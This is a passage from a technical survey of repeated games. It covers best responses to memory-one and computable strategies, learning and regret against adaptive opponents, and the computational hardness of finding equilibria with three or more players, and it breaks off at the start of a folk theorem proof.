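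The randomising rule does better because it produces different behaviour against the two kinds of opponent. Under this rule, the player always repeats their last move after mutual cooperation or after defecting alone, but has a 10% chance of switching after cooperating alone or after both defect. As a result, the player cooperates in about 70% of rounds against the nine similar opponents and defects in about 73% against the tenth. A player who could recognise each opponent and adapt to it would average 2.2 without randomising.

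This problem doesn't arise in a joint game like the five-player example. There, the player makes one move against all opponents at once, and the Markov decision process always has a pure solution.

Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, showed how to find the best memory-one strategy against any group of memory-one opponents, each played in a separate game. They derived the payoff against each opponent as a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the player's four cooperation probabilities. The payoff against the group is the average of these ratios. This average can have several peaks, so a search that only moves uphill may stop at one that isn't the highest.

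Glynatsi and Knight narrow the search to a list of candidates. In the best strategy, each of the four probabilities is 0, 1 or a value in between at which the slope of the payoff is zero. Checking every combination of these cases gives the candidates, and the one with the highest payoff is the best response. Solving the slope equations becomes intractable for large systems, so they used a numerical search that estimates the best response.

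They also tested whether a longer memory helps. Their longer-memory player could use the opponent's first two moves as well as both players' last moves, which meant choosing 17 probabilities. In 152 trials, each with two randomly generated opponents, this player often did better than the best memory-one strategy. It never did worse, as expected, since it could ignore the extra information. A longer memory has no advantage against a single known memory-one opponent, but with two opponents, the first moves can help the player tell which one it is facing.

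### Do people find the best response?

*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) tested whether people choose the best response when they know the other player's rule. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that used grim trigger. Mutual cooperation earned 75 points a round and mutual defection earned 30. Defecting against a cooperator earned 120, and cooperating against a defector earned 15. With these payoffs, the best response is to always cooperate if the chance of another round is above 0.5 and always defect if it is below.

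The researchers explained the computer's strategy, and participants had to pass a quiz before starting. Before each choice, the screen also showed what the computer was about to do. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities.

| Participants | Continuation probabilities | Decisions each | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 students, online | 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67, 0.7 | 48 | 2 |
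| 149 online workers | 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67, 0.7 | 48 | 1 |
| 101 students, in a laboratory | 0.1, 0.4, 0.67, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 | 99 | 3 |

Only 1% to 3% of each group made the best choice every time, and only 3% to 8% did so at least about 95% of the time. A single mistake in 48 or 99 decisions rules out a perfect record. In the first two groups, about 65% and 60% of choices were optimal, and average scores were only 5% and 7% below what the optimal strategy would have earned.

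In the first group, the share of participants who cooperated in the first round rose gradually with the continuation probability, from about 10% at 0.1 to 76% at 0.7. There was no sharp switch at 0.5. At 0.4, where defection is best, more than half of the participants in each of the first two groups cooperated in the first round.

Some mistakes are hard to explain as a misjudgement about the future. Once a participant had defected, the computer would defect for the rest of the game, so cooperating again could only lose the participant points. Yet more than half of the participants in the first two groups and about three-fifths of those in the third cooperated again at least once. These errors became less common with practice but did not disappear.

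Many participants also cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently trying to guess which round would be the last. In the first two groups, this became more common with experience. The chance of another round never changed during a game, so if cooperation was best at the start, it was best throughout. Still, guessing right could raise a participant's score. In the first group, 19% scored at least as many points as the optimal strategy would have earned, although only 2% had followed it.

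## Responding to players whose rules are unknown or unrestricted

Planning against known opponents works because each opponent's rule has a fixed number of internal states. If an opponent can be any computer program, a player may know every line of it and still be unable to compute a best response. If the player doesn't know the rule, they have to learn it during the game, and a single move made to test the opponent can permanently change how the opponent behaves.

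### A best response that no program can play

Nachbar and Zame showed that some strategies a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play. The proofs rely on the fact that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The following opponent, for the two-player prisoner's dilemma, is a simplified version of those that Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, constructed:

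1. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. Round 2^t asks what program t does when its input is the number t.
2. The player answers by cooperating or defecting, and the table below gives the right answer.
3. Before each move, the opponent runs the program from every past test for as many steps as there have been rounds. It never has to wait for a program that doesn't stop.
4. The opponent cooperates until one of these programs stops and shows that the player gave a wrong answer. After that, it defects forever.

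| Program t, given the number t | Right answer in round 2^t | Result of the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with output 0 | Cooperate | The opponent eventually defects forever |
| Stops with any other output | Defect | The opponent eventually defects forever |
| Never stops | Either | No penalty |

Each step is an ordinary calculation, so a computer can play this strategy. The strategy also has a best response, which is to give the right answer in every test and defect in every other round. The opponent then always cooperates. The tests become so rare that they don't affect the average payoff, which is 5, the highest possible. A player who gives even one wrong answer averages at most 1.

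But no program can give all the right answers. To see why, take any program that plays this game and use it to build another program, X. Given a number t, X simulates the match up to round 2^t and outputs 0 if the player defected in that round and 1 if the player cooperated.

X always stops, and it has some number k on the list of programs, so the test in round 2^k is about X itself. If the player defects, X outputs 0, and the right answer was to cooperate. If the player cooperates, X outputs 1, and the right answer was to defect. The player is wrong either way, and the opponent eventually runs X for long enough to find out. Every program therefore averages at most 1 against this opponent, although an average of 5 is possible.

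The same thing can happen in a larger group. In the five-player public goods game, suppose the other four all run this opponent's program and contribute whenever it would cooperate. A player who gives the right answers then earns an average of 1.6, while no program can average more than 0.

### From one example to a general result

Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved the first result of this kind, for average payoffs, and also found a computable opponent to which there is no best response. A similar opponent, adapted from Dargaj and Simonsen's proof, defects until the player first cooperates, in round t. From then on it defects once in every t + 1 rounds and cooperates in the rest. A player who always defects after round t averages 3 if t = 1, 4.6 if t = 9 and 4.96 if t = 99. There is no best response because the average keeps rising with t,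 but a player who never cooperates averages only 1. With discounting, a best response always exists, as Nachbar (1996) notes in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*.

Fortnow and Whang showed in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (1994) that the opponent can choose each move in time polynomial in the number of rounds played. Their opponent divides the game into phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones combined. It checks whether the player's moves in certain rounds match what program 1, program 2 and so on would have done, and when it finds a match, it defects for a whole phase.

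A player running program i always makes the move program i would make, so the opponent keeps finding matches. In Fortnow and Whang's game, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 and mutual defection earns 1, so each matching phase lowers the player's running average to 2.5 or less. The best response is to make the move program i would not make, which averages 4, at least 1.5 points more than any program achieves.

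These punishments end and start again, whereas the opponent in the first example punishes one mistake forever. Fortnow and Whang call opponents who may do this "vengeful". They allow for such opponents by giving the player a grace period and comparing the player's strategy only with others that make the same moves during that period. A program that makes a mistake against the first opponent during the grace period can then do as well as possible by always defecting, but no program gets close to the best payoff against Fortnow and Whang's opponent, even with a grace period.

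Discounting makes such opponents harder to construct, because a late punishment barely reduces a player's discounted payoff. Suppose two players are cooperating with δ = 0.9, and a wrong answer earns 5 points instead of 3. Losing cooperation lowers the payoff by 2 points a round, a discounted total of 20. If the punishment starts 22 rounds later, that total shrinks to less than the 2 points gained from the wrong answer. Some programs run for much longer than that before they stop, so the construction must ensure that a wrong answer brings no immediate gain.

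Nachbar and Zame proved that in many discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. These strategies also belong to subgame-perfect equilibria. Because of discounting, a program that looks far enough ahead can still get as close to the best response's payoff as the player likes.

Dargaj and Simonsen identified which two-player games have such opponents when players maximise average payoff. A game has them if and only if the player has at least two moves and some outcome pays that player more than their minmax payoff, calculated without randomisation. Rock-paper-scissors fails this test because a player who can compute the opponent's next move can win every round, so the opponent has no way to reward or punish them. The prisoner's dilemma passes, since its minmax payoff is 1 and its highest payoff is 5. If the opponent's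 strategy must also be part of an equilibrium, some equilibrium has to pay the player more than the minmax payoff, as mutual cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma. A computer can check both conditions quickly from the payoff table. Dargaj and Simonsen left open the full characterisation for three or more players.

### Are these opponents contrived?

The opponent in the first example acts against its own interests. If the player gives the right answers, the opponent gets 0 in almost every round, when it could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) concedes that a rational, self-interested player would not use such a strategy unless it belonged to a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

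Dargaj and Simonsen met this requirement by adding the tests to an ordinary equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can cooperate in every round except the tests and average 3 each. To keep the punishments credible, an opponent that discovers a wrong answer in round T defects only until round T². If it discovers one in round 100, it defects until round 10,000, by which point the punishment has taken up 99% of the game.

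A finite number of mistakes does not affect the long-run average, because cooperation resumes after each punishment. Infinitely many mistakes repeatedly pull the running average down towards 1, and Dargaj and Simonsen score play by the lowest level to which that average keeps returning. To do well, a program would therefore have to answer every test correctly from some point on. A stored list of corrections could then fix its earlier mistakes, producing a program that was never wrong, which is impossible.

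This equilibrium only partly answers the criticism. It requires the player to use a best response that no program can play, so an opponent who knows it is facing a computer can't justify its strategy by appealing to this equilibrium.

The theorems rule out a general method that takes any opponent's program and returns a best-response program, because for some opponents no such program exists. The planning method still finds exact best responses to tit for tat, grim trigger and every other rule with a fixed number of states. An opponent with no computable best response needs memory that grows without limit. It must also test the other player infinitely many times, because for any fixed number of rounds, some program has all the right answers stored in a list, although nobody may know which program it is.

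### Learning the rule by playing

Even ordinary opponents can be hard to respond to if the player doesn't know which strategy they are using. Suppose the opponent has cooperated so far and either always cooperates or uses grim trigger. The player can find out which only by defecting. With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.9, defecting from now on earns 50 instead of 30 against an unconditional cooperator, but 14 instead of 30 against grim trigger. Defecting is worthwhile only if the chance of facing an unconditional cooperator is above 4/9. Below that, the player should keep cooperating, even though this won't reveal the opponent's strategy.

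Experiments are less risky if the player can always restore the opponent's cooperation. Fortnow and Whang describe a 1989 result by Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet about finite automata in which the player can always get from any state to any other. A single program is a best response, in average payoff, to all such automata. It can experiment because any loss from a mistake is temporary. Grim trigger is not one of these automata, since nothing the player does can restore its cooperation.

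Fortnow and Whang extended the result to all finite automata by allowing a grace period. During this period, their program learns enough about the opponent to do as well as possible from then on, given the moves already made. If it defects against grim trigger during the grace period, its best option afterwards is to defect forever.

Learning can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an opponent that defects until the player makes a particular sequence of moves, like a password, and then cooperates for as long as the player defects. An opponent with 21 states can have a password of 20 moves, which allows 2^20, or about a million, passwords. Whatever strategy the player uses, there is at least one password it will not play in the first million rounds, and against the opponent with that password it earns at most 1 a round during that time. A password opponent is a small, simple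 machine, so this difficulty does not depend on undecidable questions.

The difficulty depends on the opponent's power to reward and punish. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who predicts the next move can always win the round, so nothing done earlier can spoil later payoffs. Fortnow and Whang showed that a fast program can learn to beat any finite automaton at this game in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the number of states. Another program can learn to beat every polynomial-time opponent. It keeps a list of all such opponents, assumes it is facing the first, and moves to the next whenever it loses.

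### Beliefs that include the truth

A player may also start with beliefs about which rules are likely and update them during the game. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied games in which any number of players learn this way and best respond to their beliefs. They proved that if the beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

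Beliefs are compatible in this sense if every set of possible futures that has a positive probability under the actual strategies also has a positive probability under the player's beliefs. Giving some probability to the opponent's actual strategy is enough. For example, suppose a player gives a 1% chance to the pure strategy that the opponent is using. Each time the opponent makes a move to which the player gave a probability of one half or less, the player's probability for the true strategy at least doubles. That probability can't exceed 100%, so this can happen at most six times.

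The players learn to predict the course of play, which may reveal little about the rules behind it. In the example with δ = 0.9, a player who always cooperates with a grim-trigger opponent predicts every move correctly without ever learning about the trigger. The equilibrium may also be poor. If two players both start out almost certain that the other always defects, they both defect, and each predicts the other's moves correctly.

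Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, later found conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient. But neither result explains why players' beliefs should be compatible with the truth.

No set of beliefs lets a player predict every opponent accurately. Nachbar points out that for any forecasting method, there is an opponent who defects whenever the forecast gives defection a probability of one half or less, and cooperates otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least one half in every round.

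Players must therefore treat some strategies as more plausible than others. Nachbar asked whether they could do this impartially, without favouring strategies that fit together in an equilibrium. An impartial set of plausible strategies could not depend on the payoffs, for instance, and would have to include trivial variations of its members. Ideally, players would learn to predict any opponent who uses a strategy in the set, and the set would contain a best response to their own beliefs. Nachbar proved that for many games no impartial set meets both conditions.

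In repeated matching pennies, for example, suppose each player thinks the other will always play heads, always play tails or toss a coin in every round. The best response is to watch the other player and adapt, which none of these three strategies does. If both players adapt by looking only at the first round, they then repeat the same pair of moves forever, whereas in the game's only equilibrium both toss coins. Expanding the set of strategies each player considers possible doesn't help, because the best response becomes more complicated too.

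Nachbar's theorem assumes that no move in the stage game is always at least as good as every other, so it doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma. Very impatient players of that game avoid the conflict, because always defecting is simple and is optimal whatever they believe about the other players. The theorem doesn't settle what happens when players are patient.

*Impossibility of predicting* (2012) builds on Nachbar's work. It describes simple games in which players who lack some information almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, or come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

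### Measuring regret when opponents react

Another approach measures how much better the player could have done in hindsight, which requires no beliefs about the other players. The standard measure, external regret, is the gap between the player's total payoff and what the best single move, played every round, would have earned against the moves the others actually made. Many learning algorithms keep the average regret per round small.

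External regret is misleading in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates with tit for tat for 1,000 rounds earns 3,000 points. Against the same 1,000 cooperative moves, defecting every time would have earned 5,000, so the external regret is 2,000. But tit for tat would have retaliated, so defecting every time would actually have earned only 1,004.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes these reactions into account, called "repeated policy regret". It compares the player's result with what another strategy would have earned if the opponents had responded to it according to their own rules. In the example, the best alternative is to defect only in the last round, which earns 3,002, so the regret is just 2. Two players who minimise external regret end up defecting, while two who play tit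 for tat have almost no repeated policy regret and earn 3 a round.

Liu and colleagues also proved that a player can be sure of keeping the new regret small per round only if the opponents and the alternative strategies used for comparison have imperfect memory, and those strategies also change slowly over time. Two hypothetical opponents show why the opponents' memory matters. One cooperates forever if the player's first move is to cooperate and otherwise defects forever, while the other does the reverse. The player doesn't know which opponent they face before the first move, and whatever they choose, their regret would keep growing against at least one of the two.

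The algorithms need stronger conditions than these. One of them adjusts the player's strategy in small steps, using a simplified version of the regret that considers one change at a time. Its guarantee requires the opponents' behaviour to depend very little on the past. In a two-player game with two moves, the conditions allow an opponent's chance of cooperating to vary only slightly with the history, for example between about 47% and 53%, so they exclude tit for tat.

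Another algorithm allows stronger reactions. It assumes that all players have limited memory and make each possible move with at least some minimum probability, and that the opponents change their rules slowly. A tit-for-tat player who occasionally moves at random meets these conditions. When all players minimise their regret, they can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria. In experiments with games such as the stag hunt, where cooperation pays off only if both players choose it, Liu and colleagues found that their methods could lead to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

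Large groups remain a problem because this algorithm must track every history the players might remember. If each player has two possible moves and remembers three rounds, there are 64 histories with two players, 32,768 with five, and more than 10^18 with twenty.

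## Finding an equilibrium with three or more players

Finding an equilibrium means finding a strategy for every player at once, with none of them known in advance. A fast general method exists for two players. With three or more, the problem is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game, for which nobody knows a fast method. In a prisoner's dilemma, universal defection is always an equilibrium, so the hard part is finding equilibria with higher payoffs.

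### Two players

Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, showed how to find an equilibrium of any two-player repeated game in polynomial time if the players care about average payoff. Their method builds on the folk theorem, which says roughly that patient players can sustain any achievable payoffs above their minmax payoffs:

1. Calculate each player's minmax payoff and the mix of moves with which the opponent enforces it.
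2. Choose a repeating sequence of outcomes that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs on average.
3. Both players follow the sequence, and if one departs from it, the other switches to the punishing mix forever.

A single profitable departure doesn't change the average payoff, and the punishment removes any later gain.

The first step is quick because a punisher who cares only about holding the victim down is playing a zero-sum game. Suppose the punisher makes move b with probability q(b), and the victim gets u(a, b) from answering with move a. The punisher needs the smallest v that satisfies

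Σ_b q(b)·u(a, b) ≤ v for every move a.

The unknown probabilities appear only in sums with known weights, so linear programming finds the answer.

Repetition makes it easier to find an equilibrium in a two-player game. When the game is played only once, the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD. These are search problems that always have a solution, but no fast general method for solving them is known.

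Littman and Stone's method does not cover discounting. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) presents an algorithm that works for any discount factor but finds only approximate equilibria.

### Why a third player makes punishment hard to compute

With two punishers who randomise independently, the condition becomes

Σ_b Σ_c q(b)·r(c)·u(a, b, c) ≤ v for every move a.

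The unknowns q and r now multiply each other, so linear programming no longer applies. Borgs and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Their proof turns a colouring puzzle into a game. The puzzle gives a network of n nodes and asks whether there is a way to colour every node red, green or blue so that no two linked nodes share a colour. This puzzle is NP-hard. In the game, each punisher names a node and a colour, while the victim names one of the punishers and a node. The victim gets 1 in any of the following cases and 0 otherwise:

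- The punishers name the same node but different colours.
- They name two linked nodes and the same colour.
- The victim has guessed the node that the chosen punisher named.

If a valid colouring exists, both punishers can pick nodes at random and give them their colours from it. They never contradict each other, so the victim has to guess and is right with probability 1/n. The punishers can't lower that probability, because each of them must name some node with probability at least 1/n.

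If no valid colouring exists, the victim can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). If either punisher names some node with at least that probability, the victim guesses that node. Otherwise, each punisher names every node with probability at least 2/(3n), so every pair of nodes comes up with probability at least 4/(9n²). Because there is no valid colouring, the punishers' answers must clash on at least one pair, on average. If n is at least 4, a victim who guesses at random therefore gets 1/n from the guess and enough from the clashes to bring the total to at least 1/n + 1/(3n²).

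Four nodes in a ring have a valid colouring with three colours, and the minmax payoff is 0.25. If all four nodes are linked to each other, no valid colouring exists, and the payoff is at least 0.271. With 100 nodes, the payoffs with and without a valid colouring differ by only about 0.00003. Anyone who could calculate minmax payoffs accurately enough to tell these cases apart could solve the colouring puzzle.

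The difficulty disappears if the punishers can coordinate their random choices. They could both name the same random node in each round, always in red. They would never clash, and the victim would get 1/n on any network, whether or not it has a valid colouring. Linear programming also works again, because the unknowns are now the probabilities of pairs of moves.

### A player who forces the others into equilibrium

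Equilibria might be easy to find even when punishments are hard to compute, because some equilibria may not need those punishments. Borgs and colleagues therefore proved a second result about the equilibria themselves.

The construction starts with any one-shot game and adds a player called the kibitzer, a word for an onlooker who gives unwanted advice. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the original players and suggests a move. That player then pays the kibitzer whatever they would have gained in the original game by making the suggested move instead of the one they chose. If they would have lost by switching, the kibitzer pays them the amount of the loss. There are no other payoffs.

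In matching pennies, for example, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If the player who wants the coins to match shows heads 60% of the time and the other player shows heads half the time, the second player could gain 0.2 a round on average by always showing tails. The kibitzer can suggest this and collect the 0.2. The kibitzer can collect a gain in this way unless both players show heads half the time, which is the game's equilibrium.

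The general argument runs as follows:

1. Every original player can avoid a loss by playing a best response, in the original game, to the others' mixes. The kibitzer can break even by always naming the same player and copying that player's mix.
2. All payoffs add up to 0, so in any equilibrium of the repeated game everyone gets exactly 0.
3. Suppose that in some round the original players' mixes were not an equilibrium of the original game. The kibitzer could suggest an improvement to a player who had one, collect the gain, and break even from then on.
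4. The kibitzer would then earn more than 0, which contradicts step 2. So the original players must play an equilibrium of the original game in every round.

A fast method for three-player repeated games would therefore also solve two-player one-shot games, so the three-player problem is PPAD-hard. The result holds for any fixed δ below 1, even when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. It also covers approximate equilibria, as long as the allowed error shrinks polynomially as the number of moves grows.

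Repetition adds little to the kibitzer game, because the players have no surplus to share or withhold. Borgs and colleagues answer this objection by letting each player also slightly lower everyone else's payoff without reducing their own. Players can then reward and punish each other, and the argument still holds.

The result also limits what learning algorithms can achieve, including those that minimise regret. If a fast, general-purpose algorithm were always a best response when every other player used it, a computer could find equilibria by simulating the players. Borgs and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists for three or more players unless PPAD problems can be solved quickly.

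### Restoring a fast method with cryptography

Halpern and colleagues accept the proof but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. Efficient methods matter partly because real players have limited computing power, and they argue that the definition of equilibrium should therefore reflect those limits. Borgs and colleagues require the equilibrium strategies to be polynomial-time programs but allow a deviating player to use any strategy. Halpern and colleagues count only deviations that a polynomial-time program can carry out. They also give the programs private memory, so a player can keep a secret from one round to the next.

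They then assume that secure public-key encryption exists. In such a system, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching secret key can read it. Under these assumptions, they can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed number of players. The equilibrium has three phases:

1. The players repeat a fixed sequence of moves that gives everyone a satisfactory average payoff.
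2. If someone deviates, the other players publish encryption keys. One of them then picks a random number, called a seed, and sends it in encrypted form to the other punishers. They have no separate channel, so they spell out the messages with their moves. In a game with two moves, cooperation could stand for 0 and defection for 1.
3. Each punisher uses the seed to generate the same stream of numbers, which no fast program can distinguish from random ones. They use this stream to coordinate their punishment from then on.

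In the colouring game, the two punishers could use the stream to name the same node in every round. A victim with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, predict the node and get 1 every time, but one limited to polynomial time can't do noticeably better than 1/n. The players need to be patient because the messages in the second phase take many rounds.

Punishing forever may hurt the punishers, in which case the threat is not credible. Halpern and colleagues also construct a version of subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which punishments last for a limited time and players keep changing their keys. They need new keys because, for any published key, some program contains the matching secret key, even if nobody knows how to find that program.

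| | Borgs and colleagues | Halpern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategies | Polynomial-time programs | Polynomial-time programs |
| Deviations that count | Any | Those a polynomial-time program can carry out |
| Private memory | None | A polynomial amount |
| Punishers' random choices | Independent | Coordinated through a secret seed |
| Unproved assumption | PPAD problems have no fast algorithm | Secure public-key encryption exists |
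| Finding an approximate equilibrium | Hard | Polynomial time |

The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of equilibrium. The choice of definition depends on whether a modeller wants to rule out profitable deviations that no realistic player could find.

### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

The standard PPAD problem, End of Line, involves a huge network of one-way paths in which every node has at most one node before it and at most one after it. Two short programs compute the next and previous nodes. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another node where a path starts or stops. Such a node must exist because the given path has to stop somewhere, but that path may be exponentially long.

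If P = NP, PPAD problems are easy too, so proving them hard would also prove that P ≠ NP. The best evidence that they are hard comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of proofs that PPAD is hard if various cryptographic problems are. Many of these proofs turn a long calculation into a path with one node for each step, so that finding the end of the path reveals the result. One suitable calculation is iterated squaring, which appears to have no shortcut. It squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number.

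Other proofs that PPAD is hard start from strong versions of learning with errors and the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem. Public-key encryption can also be based on either problem, so the same assumptions can support both the hardness of PPAD and the encryption in Halpern and colleagues' equilibrium. A 2026 proof by Arka Rai Choudhuri uses a lattice problem called Short Integer Solution and doesn't rely on public-key encryption.

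None of this depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. ETH concerns 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions with up to three variables each. It says that solving 3SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

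2^O(n·log log n / √(log n))

steps. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to refute ETH.

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. In its equivalent form for 3SAT, it rules out any algorithm whose running time is exponential in n^0.99 or any other fixed power of n below 1. They show that many results based on ETH, including those for three-colouring, still hold under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. Because the colouring game has only 3n moves for each punisher, calculating its minmax payoff accurately would also take nearly exponential time under it. The NP-hardness of the calculation doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

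A separate conjecture, ETH for PPAD, says that End of Line takes nearly exponential time in the length of the two programs. It has not been refuted so far, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that its original wording already allows for savings as small as those of the new 3SAT algorithms. A 3SAT algorithm fast enough to refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis would also refute ETH for PPAD, because End of Line translates into a 3SAT problem of about the same size. Even then, PPAD problems might have no polynomial-time algorithm.

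*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) uses ETH for PPAD to estimate how long it must take to find an approximate equilibrium in one-shot games with two players, who have N moves each and payoffs between 0 and 1. Under that hypothesis, when the allowed error ε shrinks slowly as N grows, finding one takes about N^((log N)/ε²) steps, so a search method from 2003 is close to the best possible.

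Golowich also assumed a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which is roughly that finding an approximate equilibrium of certain many-player games is hard even if a small fraction of the players may be far from a best response. OpenAI has since proved this conjecture in "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), so Golowich's estimate now depends only on ETH for PPAD.

### Could the players learn an equilibrium instead?

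Economists sometimes reply to hardness results that players will reach an equilibrium through experience, even if nobody can calculate it in advance. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) examined this idea in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* for players who repeatedly adjust their mixed moves in a one-shot game. They asked whether any adjustment rule is quick to compute at each step and leads to an equilibrium in every game, from every starting point. Nobody has found such a rule in over seventy years.

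An earlier theorem had ruled out a strict form of convergence, but its proof used a game with unusual ties between moves. Biggar and colleagues show that some rules always converge in games without such ties. One rule picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it. Even the first step is hard to compute, because it reveals the direction of the equilibrium. They prove that a computer can find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time, so a fast way to compute the first step would also give a fast way to solve every PPAD problem.

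They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always converges, even one that takes exponentially many steps. The conjecture is still open, and they give reasons to think that the usual methods of proof won't settle it.

### What remains hard in a prisoner's dilemma

These hardness results largely do not apply to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which defection is always a player's better move and one player's defection never helps another. In such a game, each player's minmax payoff is what they get when everyone defects, as in the five-player public goods game. For a 20-player game with uneven payoffs, the full payoff table has almost 21 million entries, but that one outcome gives all 20 minmax payoffs.

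The second condition matters because without it, the harshest punishment can be hard to compute. Suppose defection is always better for the player who defects, but a player also loses 1 point for every pair of linked opponents who make different moves. The harshest punishment now requires some opponents to cooperate and others to defect. Finding it means splitting the network of opponents into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is NP-hard.

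NP-hardness and PPAD-hardness describe how the work of solving a problem increases with its size, so they don't apply to a single three-player dilemma with two moves each and 24 payoffs. In the colouring and kibitzer games, the number of moves grows. Adding players can also make the problem hard. Borgs and colleagues prove that minmax payoffs are NP-hard to compute in a traffic game where many drivers choose routes between different places and roads slow down when drivers share them.

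Making the players interchangeable helps only if they also have few moves. Borgs and colleagues show that minmax payoffs stay NP-hard to approximate in symmetric three-player games with many moves. For one-shot symmetric games with payoffs of 0 or 1, where an error of 1 is trivial to achieve, Deng and colleagues prove that, under ETH for PPAD, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed error below 1 for every fixed number of players.

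Borgs and colleagues prove that minmax payoffs are easy to approximate to any fixed accuracy when a game has few moves and each player's payoff depends only on their own move and on how many others choose each move. Their method rounds each punisher's probabilities to multiples of a small step and counts how many punishers use each rounded mix, ignoring who they are. With 19 punishers, two moves and steps of 0.1, this leaves about 20 million combinations instead of 6 × 10^19. A useful guarantee requires much finer steps, but counting reduces the number of combinations in the same way.

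Finding a very precise equilibrium can still be hard in such games, because the players may have different payoff tables. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) considers one-shot games with n players and payoffs between 0 and 1. Earlier methods find an equilibrium in polynomial time if the allowed error is slightly larger than 1/n. At an error of exactly 1/n, no polynomial-time method exists under ETH for PPAD, even if each player has only three moves. With two moves each, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard when the allowed error is exponentially small. A prisoner's dilemma also avoids this difficulty, since its one-shot equilibrium is known exactly.

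Finding an equilibrium with higher payoffs than universal defection can be harder. Even in one-shot two-player games, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which neither player gets a negative payoff, according to a 1989 result by Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel that Borgs and colleagues cite.

In a repeated dilemma with interchangeable players, the highest total payoff is easy to find because the total depends only on how many players contribute. With 20 players, there are only 21 totals to compare. When payoffs are uneven, the total can also depend on which players contribute. Suppose players are linked in a network, and each loses 1 by contributing and gains 2 if at least one neighbour contributes. A player always does better by defecting, and defecting never helps anyone else. Each player gets 1 if all contribute and 0 if all defect.

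With five players, four of them linked only to the fifth, universal contribution gives a total payoff of 5. The total rises to 8 if only the central player and one other contribute, because everyone still has a contributing neighbour. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5 and any deviation leads everyone to defect forever.

In a larger network, the best equilibrium has the smallest group of contributors that gives every player a contributing neighbour. Finding that group is NP-hard, even though every player has just two moves and the minmax payoffs are all 0.

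A modeller can still solve moderately large cases by listing the outcomes of a single round. If the players care about average payoff, the modeller can use linear programming to find the frequencies of outcomes that maximise the total payoff while giving everyone at least their minmax payoff. Twenty players produce about a million outcomes, which is manageable, but fifty produce about 10^15. Describing all the equilibrium payoffs is harder still, because they form a region with as many dimensions as there are players.

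## Assuming very patient players: what a discount factor near one buys and costs

A repeated prisoner's dilemma can have too many equilibria to list, but their payoffs are easy to describe if the players are patient enough. According to the folk theorem, almost any payoffs the group can achieve are then possible in equilibrium, as long as every player gets more than their minmax payoff. Littman and Stone's two-player method relies on this theorem.

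### How the proof works

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a short proof that constructs an equilibrium for any chosen payoffs. An uneven version of the five-player public goods game shows how this works. Suppose the fifth player gets only 0.15 from each unit in the pool, while the other four still get 0.4. If everyone always contributes, the first four players get 1 a round, but the fifth loses 0.25 and would prefer universal defection. The players can solve this problem in three steps:

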